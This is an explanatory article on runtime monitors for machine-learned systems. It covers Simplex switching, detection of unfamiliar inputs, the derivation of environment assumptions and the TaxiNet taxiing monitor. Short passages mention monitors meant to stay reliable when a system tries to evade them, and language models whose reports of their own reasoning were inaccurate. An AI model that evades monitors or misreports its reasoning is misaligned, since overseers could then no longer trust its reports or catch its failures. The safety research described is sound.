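# Runtime monitors that detect when an AI system leaves its safe region

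## Runtime monitors and the safe region of a learned system

A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when a stated condition fails or is about to fail. Engineers have long built monitors into safety-critical machines. They analyse the hazards, write rules that the machine must obey, and add a device that checks those rules during operation. This approach works well where instruments can measure the relevant quantities and experts can identify the hazards in advance, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*.

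Rule-based monitors are hard to write for machine-learned systems. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images learns from examples, and nobody can write an intelligible rule that defines "safe" in terms of its internal activations. Often no other instrument on board does the same task. Researchers have therefore turned to learned monitors, whose decision rules are fitted to data rather than taken from a written specification. A specification states precisely what the whole system must do, such as stay within 2.5 metres of a centreline, and the system's safe region is the set of states and conditions in which it meets its safety specification. A learned system can pass every test its developers devise and then meet conditions they never tried, so the monitor has to detect a departure from the safe region while there is still time to act.

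### The verification question

Engineers would not need to check a system during operation if they could prove beforehand that it is safe everywhere. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that supplies such proofs, takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to prove (Φ). These labels come from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020). The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If S does not, the verifier usually provides a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates Φ.

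Seshia and colleagues use a car with automatic emergency braking as their running example. A neural network classifies what is ahead from camera images, and a controller applies the brakes. The specification Φ requires the car to keep a minimum distance from any object. They advise stating Φ for the whole car, because a formal specification of the network alone would need a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", which may be impossible to write.

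The system S is already hard to handle. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, and the networks in question had up to 60 million parameters. The environment E is harder still, because S is at least a definite program, while no such definition exists for the city traffic around a car. A device driver's environment can act on it only through a defined interface, so engineers can verify the driver against a model environment that can do anything the interface permits, and the proof also covers the real environment. On a road, nobody can list all the variables or even say how many other agents there will be. If the model allows every conceivable behaviour, the verifier reports many collisions that could never happen. If it uses probabilities instead, someone has to estimate them from data, and the estimates are themselves uncertain. Human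 drivers make E even less predictable. Asking for a full description of E is also somewhat circular, because designers often choose machine learning precisely where the surroundings are too complex to describe.

A proof is still possible if E is narrow enough, but it holds only while the real surroundings resemble the model. Seshia and colleagues conclude that an unconditional proof of safety is unlikely even if researchers solve all the other problems of specification and verification. They propose proving what can be proved at design time, under explicit assumptions, then checking the system at run time and responding when an assumption fails. The paper first appeared in July 2016, and in its second version Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) already argued for combining design-time with run-time verification. In the 2020 text, they add that extracting assumptions about the environment, turning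 them into monitors and devising responses "remain a largely unsolved problem", and that they had managed the extraction only in very simple cases.

Runtime monitors are still needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) places the monitoring of running systems under "control", one of its four research areas. The research frontiers it lists include more effective monitors and monitors that stay reliable when a system tries to evade them. According to the paper, current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurance about the behaviour of the most capable AI systems.

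### The Simplex architecture

For the run-time half, Seshia and colleagues point to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. The fallback controller, usually called the baseline controller in the literature, is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system safe when it starts in any of a known set of states. A decision module reads the system's state at fixed intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

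That known set of starting states is the recovery region, which lies inside the safe region and is smaller. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues modelled a car approaching a stop sign with a braking rate of 0.5, in abstract units of distance and time. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² units of road to stop, so at speed 2 it needs 4 units. A car travelling at speed 2 and 3 units short of the sign is still in the safe region, but it has left the recovery region because it will run past the sign even if the fallback controller takes over immediately.

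The decision module must therefore look one interval ahead. At each reading it does the following:

1. It takes the current state and the command that the advanced controller has just issued.
2. It computes every state the system could reach under that command before the next reading.
3. If none of these states is unsafe, and every state possible at the end of the interval lies in the recovery region, the advanced controller stays in charge.
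4. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once.

Suppose the car is 6 units from the sign at speed 2, with a reading every 0.1 time units. If the advanced controller commands a steady speed, the car will be 5.8 units away at the next reading and will need 4 units to stop, so the advanced controller stays in control. If it commands an acceleration of 5, the car will be 5.775 units away at speed 2.5 and will need 6.25 units to stop. The module therefore switches to the fallback controller now, while the car can still stop in time.

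The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts in the recovery region, and the module never lets the advanced controller take it to a reading outside that region or through an unsafe state on the way. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. The module also doesn't need to know whether a command is the right one. Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the module only has to establish that the resulting state stays within the margin of the simple controller. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a second controller based on control laws from the older 747.

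The guarantee, though, depends on the proof for the fallback controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) complain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many published designs simply assume such a proof, and they write that without it all the safety guarantees are lost. Proof methods can also make the module too cautious. They approximate, and the recovery region they certify is usually smaller than the true one, so the module hands over control when it need not. In a mild form of this problem, Yang and colleagues' numerical method found a proof for the stop-sign car only after they moved the sign 1.3 units closer in the calculation.

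For learned systems, the more serious condition is that the module needs the true state and a correct model of how it changes. In the car with emergency braking, the neural network supplies the distance to an obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle, a module that uses the same distance estimate will compute the recovery region from a wrong number. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles and the proof for a rate of 0.5 no longer applies. "The brakes deliver at least 0.5" is an environment assumption, a condition on the surroundings under which the system is guaranteed to meet its specification. Simplex protects against a bad controller, but the perception and the environment assumptions have to be checked separately.

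### Unfamiliar inputs, errors and failures

A monitor can check whether the system is still in the conditions it was built for. Car makers call the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work safely, such as weather, place and time of day, its operational design domain (ODD). The European aviation regulator EASA has adopted the term for machine-learning components. An ODD monitor compares measured conditions with the stated ones. But designers often use machine learning because they cannot state the conditions fully, and limits on weather and position may not match the limits of what a network can handle. Dario and colleagues stress that operating outside the ODD does not always lead to danger, and that failures can occur well inside it.

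Another candidate uses the training data as the reference. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. It may differ in appearance, such as fog or a new camera, or in content, such as a kind of object missing from the training images. This definition doesn't set a clear boundary. When Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, but no step marks the point where the photographs became OOD.

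Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to error. In the same experiment, the network still recognised a cat in a photograph even after the strongest brightening, so an alarm would have rejected a correct answer. It also labelled an unaltered picture of a frog from the test set as a ship. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to flag the frog, and the same kind of mistake about a pedestrian could kill someone.

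To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that always identifies images from outside the training distribution, on 27 test sets with two network designs each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, which guarantees a wrong answer, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were altered or deliberately manipulated. The exact share depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in each test set, and the small photographs used in the tests are very different from a vehicle's camera images. Still, any detector that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will miss errors on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by the errors they catch.

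Most actual detectors measure either how unsure a classifier is about its label or how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither quantity measures how unfamiliar the input is, which is another reason these detectors fall short of the perfect one. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A common feature-distance method separated the dogs from the familiar classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features hardly distinguished them.

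Detecting every error the network makes is not the same as detecting danger. A component error is a wrong output from one part, such as a missed object in a single image, while a system-level failure is unsafe behavior by the whole system, such as a collision or an aircraft leaving the runway. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose vision network overlooks a distant bird of an unfamiliar species. That error matters much less than overlooking a nearby tree. The consequences depend on the drone's position and speed and on whether the error persists over many images, so a monitor that processes one image at a time lacks much of the information it needs.

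A monitor can fail to raise an alarm in a dangerous situation (a miss), which reduces safety. It can also raise an alarm in a safe situation (a false alarm), which reduces availability because the system stops or slows down unnecessarily.

An alarm must also come early enough for the system to respond. Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it predicts. If the stop-sign car holds a speed of 2, it needs 4 units of distance to stop. An alarm one time unit before the car would cross the line is correct but too late, because the car is then only 2 units from the sign. The alarm has to come at least two time units ahead, while the car is still in the recovery region. The system also needs a safe fallback to switch to. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose some action, even when its monitor reports that a component has become unreliable, and that a drone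 that responds by landing on a busy road has created a new hazard. They consider proofs that cover the monitor and fallback together broadly understudied for systems as complex as the drone.

### Two senses of "introspective"

Seshia and colleagues call their method for deciding what to monitor "introspective". An algorithm analyses the system, usually at design time, and identifies assumptions about the environment that suffice to guarantee Φ. They want the weakest such assumptions. A needlessly strong one would fail, and set off an alarm, in situations where the system is safe. The available sensors must also be able to check the assumptions, so engineers may have to accept stronger ones, according to the 2017 version. The formal statement of this problem, introspective environment modelling (IEM), builds on the same S, E and Φ.

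In everyday speech, introspection instead means a subject's report on itself. Learned systems produce such reports too, as when a classifier attaches a confidence score to its label or a language model describes how it reached an answer. An assumption derived by analysis is a statement about the world, and another engineer can test it or repeat the derivation. A self-report deserves less trust because it comes from the component whose reliability is in doubt. Sinha and colleagues note that the confidence scores of classification networks are often wrongly high on OOD inputs. Casper and colleagues describe language models that reported reasoning their way to an answer they had taken from a hint. In a companion report on AI agents, the Singapore document calls for continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reporting.

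Monitors that use a network's internal features fall somewhere between the two. An outside party, not the network, sets the rule and the threshold. But the monitor can use only the distinctions the network has learned, which is why the feature-distance method could barely detect the dogs.

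## A self-driving car that derives the assumptions it must monitor

A monitor can check an assumption about the environment only after someone has stated it. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) formalizes the problem of deriving such assumptions from the system itself and works through two examples from driving.

Engineers can face three kinds of uncertainty about the environment E. Under what Seshia calls uncertainty about parameters, they know which variables matter and which equations govern them, but not the numbers in the equations, such as the friction of the road. Measurement or machine learning can often estimate these numbers. Under uncertainty about dynamics, engineers know the variables, such as the positions of nearby cars, but not how they will change, because they can't predict when a driver will change lanes. Under uncertainty about variables, they cannot list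 the agents that will be present. IEM is meant for the last two kinds, which are much harder to handle than the first.

### The formal problem

The system S has an internal state, receives sensor readings y and sends commands z to its actuators. Engineers want it to satisfy a specification Φ*, which also refers to the state of the environment. For a car, Φ* might require that the distance to every object always be greater than zero. No monitor can check Φ*, because nobody can list every object. Seshia therefore replaces it with a specification Φ that refers only to the system's state, y and z. For the car, Φ covers the objects that the sensors detect, over a short window of time.

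A sensor model, Σ, links the two. If engineers know the possible states of the environment, Σ maps each state to the readings it can produce. If they don't, Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences in that set. Replacing Φ* with Φ is sound only if every system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ* in every environment consistent with Σ.

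Given S, Σ and Φ, the IEM problem is to find an assumption Ψ, stated in terms of the system's state, y and z, such that S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

On its own, this problem has two useless solutions. If Ψ is "false", the implication holds trivially and the monitor raises an alarm all the time. If Ψ is Φ itself, the implication is again trivial and the alarm comes at the moment of failure. Seshia's further demands exclude both:

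- Ψ must be cheap to monitor. The time and memory for a check should grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not at all.
- If Φ is going to fail, Ψ must fail well before it, so that the system can switch to a degraded mode with a weaker specification.
- Ψ should be the weakest assumption that meets the other demands.

A longer lead time requires a stronger assumption, because an assumption that fails early will sometimes fail in situations that would have ended well. "Weakest" therefore has to mean weakest for a given lead time. Where a human operator may take over, Seshia also wants the assumption in a form the operator can understand.

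### Five cars in the slow lane

In the road example, an autonomous car travels at 20 m/s in an empty left lane. The right lane holds a slow line of five cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. The autonomous car's LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, has a range of 300 m. Seshia assumes that the scanner covers the whole scene and measures every position and speed perfectly. The autonomous car drives straight ahead and brakes to a stop if something moves into its path.

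Seshia derives the assumption by hand:

1. Braking from 20 m/s takes 24 to 48 m depending on the road surface, and the example uses 40 m. Cars C, D and E are farther away than that, so the autonomous car can stop before it reaches them whatever they do.
2. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars at most 2 m wide. If both cars drive in the middle of their lanes, there is a gap of 1 m between their sides.
3. The autonomous car is given 2 seconds to stop. Car B cannot close the gap in that time if it moves sideways at less than 0.5 m/s.
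4. Car A gets a limit of 1 m/s, which corresponds to closing the gap in one second. Seshia does not give its position, but the number fits a car about 20 m ahead.

The resulting Ψ, which takes two comparisons to check, requires A's sideways speed to stay below 1 m/s and B's below 0.5 m/s until the next sensor reading. That reading comes a few milliseconds later, and the car must then evaluate the conditions again.

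The 2-second figure is wrong because it assumes that the car covers the 40 m at a steady 20 m/s, although it is braking. Under constant deceleration, its average speed is 10 m/s, so it needs 4 seconds to stop. B's limit, calculated as before, drops to 1 m in 4 s, or about 0.25 m/s. If A is 20 m ahead, the braking car reaches it after about 1.17 seconds, and A's limit drops to about 0.85 m/s.

The mistake could cause a crash. Suppose B is 38 m ahead and drifts left at 0.4 m/s. This speed is below the published limit, so the monitor raises no alarm. Even if the autonomous car brakes at full strength from that instant, B closes the lateral gap after 2.5 seconds, and the autonomous car reaches B about 0.6 seconds later, still moving at roughly 4.5 m/s.

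Hand-derived assumptions are fragile in this way even when the example has perfect sensors and only two cars that matter. An error that makes Ψ too weak causes misses, and the monitor cannot reveal the error because it only checks the limits Ψ contains. Ψ also omits the assumption about braking distance. On a surface where the car needs 48 m, it takes 4.8 seconds to stop and B's limit falls to about 0.21 m/s. Any car between 40 and 48 m ahead would also need a limit, but Ψ sets none.

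A simpler design avoids some of this work by choosing the assumption first. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated delivery robot an assumed maximum speed for moving obstacles. A model checker, a program that searches all behaviours of a model, verified that the robot never drives into an obstacle if the assumption holds. During operation, a monitor compares the assumption with the observed obstacles. In their example, an assumed maximum of 0.2 holds while obstacles move at up to 0.15, and the robot enters a safe state once they reach 0.25. Like Seshia's example, the paper treats braking as if the vehicle held its speed. It multiplies speed by braking time, which under constant deceleration gives twice the true distance, an error on the safe side. Seshia's example divides distance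 by speed, which gives half the true time.

### Deriving the assumption from a game

To replace the manual reasoning, Seshia used an algorithm that Li, Sadigh and colleagues presented in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (2014). They designed it for cars that drive themselves most of the time and hand over to a human driver when necessary. The algorithm builds the controller and the monitor together.

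The input is a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. "G p" means that p holds at every step, "X p" that it holds at the next step, and "F p" that it holds eventually. The specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees" in a restricted language called GR(1). Algorithms can construct a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas the time for unrestricted temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*).

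The algorithm treats the controller and the environment as opponents in a game. If some controller meets the guarantees against every move that the assumptions allow, the specification is realizable and needs no further assumption. Otherwise the environment has a counterstrategy, a plan that forces a violation whatever the controller does. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws the counterstrategy as a graph. Each node is a situation in the game, and each edge is a move by the environment with a legal reply by the controller.
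2. It marks the error nodes. Some are dead ends, where the controller has no legal reply left. Others lie on cycles in which the environment can trap the controller forever, so that it never reaches a goal.
3. It contracts each set of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node. The result is an acyclic graph, in which every path leads onwards from a starting node.
4. It gives each edge a weight, the cost of raising an alarm there. An edge straight into an error node has weight 1. For other edges, the weight is a penalty chosen by the user, times the number of steps from the edge's starting node to the nearest error, divided by the number of moves open to the environment.
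5. It removes all nodes fewer than T steps from an error, where T is the warning time that the driver needs. In the remaining graph it finds the minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the starting nodes from the danger.
6. It turns each edge in the cut into a condition of the form G(a → ¬X b), which means "whenever a holds, b must not hold at the next step".

The weights penalize unnecessary alarms and long periods of driver control. An alarm raised far from an error would keep the driver in control for longer. It is also less likely to be justified, because the environment would need to make several hostile moves in a row to cause the error. If the environment picks its moves at random, a hostile move is less likely when more moves are possible. Li, Sadigh and colleagues chose this probability model for ease of presentation and say that others would work.

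The algorithm adds the new conditions as assumptions and constructs the controller. The monitor only has to compare each pair of consecutive steps with the list of forbidden moves. Li, Sadigh and colleagues prove that the monitor warns at least T steps before any unsafe state and that the controller behaves correctly until the handover. The proof requires the starting state to be at least T steps from any error. It also requires the counterstrategy that forces a violation as quickly as possible, because a slower one could miss a shorter route to failure.

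### Following a car

Both papers apply the method to a road divided into ten numbered squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. Car A must follow car B and keep it in sight. Car C is other traffic. A sees two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. At each step, A and C can move up to two squares, and B can move only one.

The specification is unrealizable because C can get in the way. If C is on square 5, B on 8 and A on 4 or 6, C can block A's view and make it lose B in one step. For T = 1, the algorithm returns three conditions, of which this is the first:

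G((A = 4 ∧ B = 6 ∧ C = 1) → ¬X(B = 8 ∧ C = 5))

In words, whenever A is on square 4, B is on 6 and C is on 1, B must not move to 8 while C moves to 5 in the next step. The other two conditions start from the same positions and forbid B from staying on 6 while C moves to 3 or to 5.

These conditions are precise and easy to check, and they come from the specification, so nobody has to guess which moves are dangerous. But they would produce many alarms, because ordinary traffic can violate them. A car behind violates the second condition if it moves up one square while the car in front waits. The conditions also give drivers little warning. Li, Sadigh and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If each step lasted one second, the slowest drivers would need a warning three steps ahead. No monitor could give that warning here, because C can force the failure within two steps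 of the start.

Seshia names three limits of the method. It builds the graph explicitly, node by node, so it does not scale to large problems. Three cars on ten squares have 720 possible arrangements, but ten cars on a hundred squares have about 6 × 10¹⁹. It also works only where dividing the world into discrete states makes sense for planning, and it uses a highly simplified sensor model. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) loosens the restriction to true-or-false variables by allowing conditions that contain arithmetic on real numbers, which it translates into finite formulas for automatic solvers, although time still advances in steps.

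### Assumptions that are true only on paper

A controller can satisfy Ψ ⇒ Φ by making the environment violate the assumption Ψ, because the implication also holds when Ψ is false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) gives the example of a robot that stands next to a door forever, so that the door can never open. This makes the environment violate its assumptions, so the robot formally wins without doing any of its work.

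A small example in the 2014 paper has a related problem. The environment controls x and the controller sets y. When x is false, y must be false, and y must be true infinitely often. The specification already assumes that x is false infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping x false from some point on. The algorithm then adds the assumption that, from every legal state, x is never false at the next step. No environment can satisfy both assumptions, so the new specification holds only because its assumptions contradict each other, and an alarm is certain eventually.

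In this example, it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that x is true infinitely often, because the controller can set y to true on those occasions. But no monitor could report a violation of this assumption, because x might still become true however long it has been false. The template G(a → ¬X b) guarantees that a monitor can detect a violation at once, but it cannot express some of the weakest assumptions.

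Researchers have tried to define a good assumption more carefully. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) looks for minimal restrictions on the environment that let the controller win. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) notes that computing these minimal restrictions is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. It gives up minimality and requires three other properties. The assumption must be sufficient for the controller to win. The environment must be able to satisfy it whatever the controller does, which rules out the robot's trick with the door. The assumption must also allow every run in which Φ holds. For a game with n positions, the paper's algorithm finds such an assumption in time at most proportional to n⁴.

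That last property suits their purpose, which is to design several components separately, but it doesn't suit a monitor. If Ψ allows every run in which Φ holds, Ψ can fail only when Φ is bound to fail too. An alarm would then come too late for any continuation to satisfy Φ, so the fallback could at best satisfy a weaker specification.

Engineers can also check for the trap after they have built a controller. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) checks whether automatically constructed robot controllers can make the assumptions about their environment impossible to satisfy. It distinguishes between controllers that can do this from every starting situation and those that can do it only later in a run.

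There may not be a single weakest assumption either. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, model the environment as a state machine and compute which extra transitions a system can tolerate. They usually want the largest such set, but their small running example has three that can't be extended, and none contains another, so someone has to decide which one to allow the environment.

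They also tried the analysis on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused fatal overdoses. Standard verification of their model finds the machine safe as long as the nurse chooses a beam, presses enter, waits for the "beam ready" message and fires. The new analysis shows that the Therac-25 tolerates strictly fewer departures from this routine than the related Therac-20, and the difference exposes the software bug. Investigators had known about the bug for decades, so this tests the method on a known fault, but analyzing the machine's assumptions about its operators would have pointed to it.

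Even a well-formed assumption may be false of the real world. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, not because they describe the environment. The warning applies to the minimum-cut algorithm, which finds a minimal restriction that makes the specification achievable, without data on whether real drivers respect it. Georgescu and colleagues also stress that a controller built under an assumption may do anything once the assumption fails. Their method searches for a weaker assumption that permits the observed violation, while giving up as few guarantees as possible. In five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees.

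Chen et al. (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, start from data instead. They learn a cautious bound that covers the environment's behaviour with high probability, try to verify the system under that bound, and use any counterexamples to refine it. One of their two tests was a lane change, with data from real drivers. Such a bound is more likely to be true of the drivers in the data, but it holds only with high probability and only for similar traffic.

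### Mining assumptions from simulations

Car makers and aerospace companies often have a detailed simulation of a component but no state machine that a game-based algorithm could use. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, treat the search for an assumption as a classification problem. They feed random input signals into the simulation and label each one good or bad according to whether the output meets its requirement. Their program then tries formulas in order of length until one separates the good signals from the bad. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, which describes continuous quantities over stretches of time, so the method doesn't need to divide the road into squares. An optimiser then looks for a signal that satisfies the formula but breaks the requirement. If it finds one, the program adds that signal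 to the bad ones and continues the search.

In one test, a car's engine must not exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car must not exceed 120 mph. From 300 training signals, the program learned in 28 seconds that the throttle must stay below about 40.4 between times 240 and 480 of the run. An engineer can read and question that rule. The rule classified 98% of 300 test signals correctly.

By definition, an environment assumption allows no exceptions, but a search that finds no counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The quality of the result also depends on the sampled signals. In a test model the researchers built, the output became too large if a second input fell below zero within 3 seconds of the first, but the program learned a limit of 5 seconds. Mohammadinejad and colleagues say the likely reason is that the training signals contained no delays between 3 and 5 seconds.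 This error makes the assumption too strong and would cause false alarms. A gap elsewhere in the samples could just as easily make it too weak. The method also has no parameter like T, so nothing ensures that the assumption fails early enough to leave time to act.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing proof. Its tool runs simulated tests, then searches for an assumption with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines formulas and keeps the better ones. A model checker then tries to prove that the component meets its requirement whenever the formula holds. If the proof succeeds, the assumption is sound; if not, the tool generates more tests and tries again. The tool found a sound assumption for 31 of 32 combinations of requirements and input shapes, compared with 26 for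 decision trees, which the team had used before, and 22 for random search.

Engineers want an assumption to be informative as well as sound, meaning that it accepts as many safe inputs as possible. This is the same property that Seshia calls weakness. The two goals conflicted in a control component of a maritime satellite. One requirement limits the torque on a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite, when the satellite already points in the right direction. The team and the satellite's engineers wrote down the condition under which this requirement holds. It combines rotation speeds and wheel momentum in an expression with ten terms, which must stay between −1 and 1. The model checker could neither prove nor refute that this condition was sufficient, but it could prove that a much simpler condition, which allows fewer inputs, was sufficient.

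The engineers therefore had to choose between a proved assumption that rejects safe inputs and a more accurate one without a proof. The tool's formulas came close to the handwritten one when it was set to favour accuracy, but it needed around six hours when it was set to favour proof. These results cover one component over one second of operation. The model checker could not load the complete satellite model, and the team had to replace 19 blocks by hand before using it on the component alone.

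Mining is thus no longer limited to discrete states, and it can produce proofs for single components. These methods still assume the input signals are accurate, so Seshia's third limit, idealised sensors, remains.

### Whether a sensor model is easier to build

IEM models the sensors instead of the environment. Seshia concedes that a realistic model of sensor noise and errors is hard to build, but expects it to be easier than modelling the environment, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. But a sensor's errors depend on what is in front of it. To specify which readings a LiDAR can produce, engineers need to account for heavy rain, dark paint and mirrored surfaces, so they still have to list what the environment may contain.

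Suppose two environments produce the same readings, one with an empty road and one with a car ahead that the LiDAR fails to detect. If Σ is simply a set of possible sequences of readings, it must include those of an empty road, so both environments are consistent with it. The system behaves identically in both and satisfies Φ, which covers only detected objects, but in the second environment it hits the car and violates Φ*. The condition that makes it sound to replace Φ* with Φ therefore fails in the case of unknown variables, which IEM was designed to handle.

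Seshia's road example avoids this problem only because it assumes that the LiDAR detects everything in the scene. In general, engineers have to add a claim that connects the world to the readings, such as "the scanner detects every object above a certain size within 100 m". That claim is also an environment assumption, and the same scanner cannot check it, because an undetected object does not appear in its readings.

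IEM is still useful despite this objection. A claim about detection covers much less than a model of traffic, since it doesn't include how drivers behave. A manufacturer can test a scanner against many materials and in many kinds of weather, and use the results for every car that carries it. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar, can expose some of the failures. Some sensing assumptions are also easy to monitor. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) cites a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones. A monitor can count missing measurements, though not wrong ones that look normal.

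Their survey suggests that researchers rarely do this work. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024, and sorted them by subject. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensing and perception only 8.5%. They conclude that many analyses assume accurate sensing without stating it, even where the safety guarantee depends on it. The survey covers only a selection of papers, and some sensing assumptions may be hidden inside broader models, but the shortage is in sensing and perception, the part of the problem that IEM relies on most.

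Seshia's argument from the small number of sensor types is strongest for instruments with well-understood physics, and much weaker when a neural network turns camera images into positions and distances. The network is then part of the sensor, and its errors depend on the same open-ended variety of scenes that made E impossible to model. Engineers can state assumptions about the network's outputs directly, or fit a monitor to examples of failure instead of deriving Ψ.

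## An aircraft taxiing monitor learned from simulation

When engineers cannot derive an environment assumption from a model, they can run the system many times in a simulator, record when it fails and fit a monitor to the records. Torfah, Junges and colleagues did this in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021) for TaxiNet, an experimental neural network for taxiing aircraft. Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

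### TaxiNet and its failures

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves, and the cycle repeats with an image from the new position. One bad estimate may do little harm because the next image allows a correction, but a series of bad estimates in the same direction can steer the aircraft off the runway.

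Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, but nobody knew under which conditions the system would meet it. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions that made the system violate the requirement. They used VerifAI, an open-source toolkit for testing systems with learned components. The Boeing members of the team gave the network to the Berkeley members without describing the training images, so the testers did not know in advance where the network was likely to fail.

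The researchers described the environments for VerifAI to test using Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over scenes. Their program picks a time between 6 am and 6 pm and makes it rain in a third of the runs, with matching cloud cover. It places the aircraft up to 8 m to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway, pointing up to 30 degrees off course. VerifAI draws a scene from this distribution, and the flight simulator X-Plane renders the camera images and simulates the aircraft's motion. VerifAI then scores the run by its margin. Under the 1.5 m rule, a run in which the aircraft strays at most 1.1 m scores +0.4, and one in which it strays 4 m scores −2.5. Search algorithms can use these scores to move towards conditions where the system comes close to failing.

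Because many runs started far from the centreline, the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 m of it, and passed if it then stayed there for the rest of the 30-second run. With TaxiNet, the aircraft passed only 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft passed every time, so the network had caused all the failures.

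Some causes were easy to see in the data. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Its erratic performance on clear afternoons was more puzzling, since it did very well in the bright light of noon. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the fluctuations disappeared.

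### From simulation runs to a monitor

People found these causes by studying plots. Torfah and colleagues automated the next step, from simulation records to a monitor that predicts failures during operation. Their method works as follows:

1. **Simulation.** VerifAI runs the system in scenes drawn from the Scenic program and records what happens. The experiment used 500 runs and a looser limit than Boeing's. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
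2. **Mapping.** A simulator knows everything about its scene, but a monitor can use only what the aircraft can observe. The mapper drops all other quantities, along with any that are unreliable. It can also compute new ones, such as a summary of recent changes in heading.
3. **Windowing.** The program cuts each run into short segments of fixed length, which can begin at any point. This keeps the monitor from depending on events that no longer matter.
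4. **Labelling.** Each segment gets a label according to what happened afterwards. The program skips 5 time steps, the prediction horizon, and checks the 10 steps after that. The label is "safe" if the property holds in at least 8 of them.
5. **Disambiguation.** Two identical segments can have different labels. The program can label both unsafe, which is the cautious choice, or average their scores.
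6. **Learning.** An algorithm fits a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the inputs that ends in "alarm" or "no alarm". An engineer can read the tree and question it.

An aircraft that is out of bounds in two of the ten steps is still labeled safe, so the monitor learns to ignore brief deviations. The five skipped steps provide the lead time, so engineers should set their number according to how long the fallback needs.

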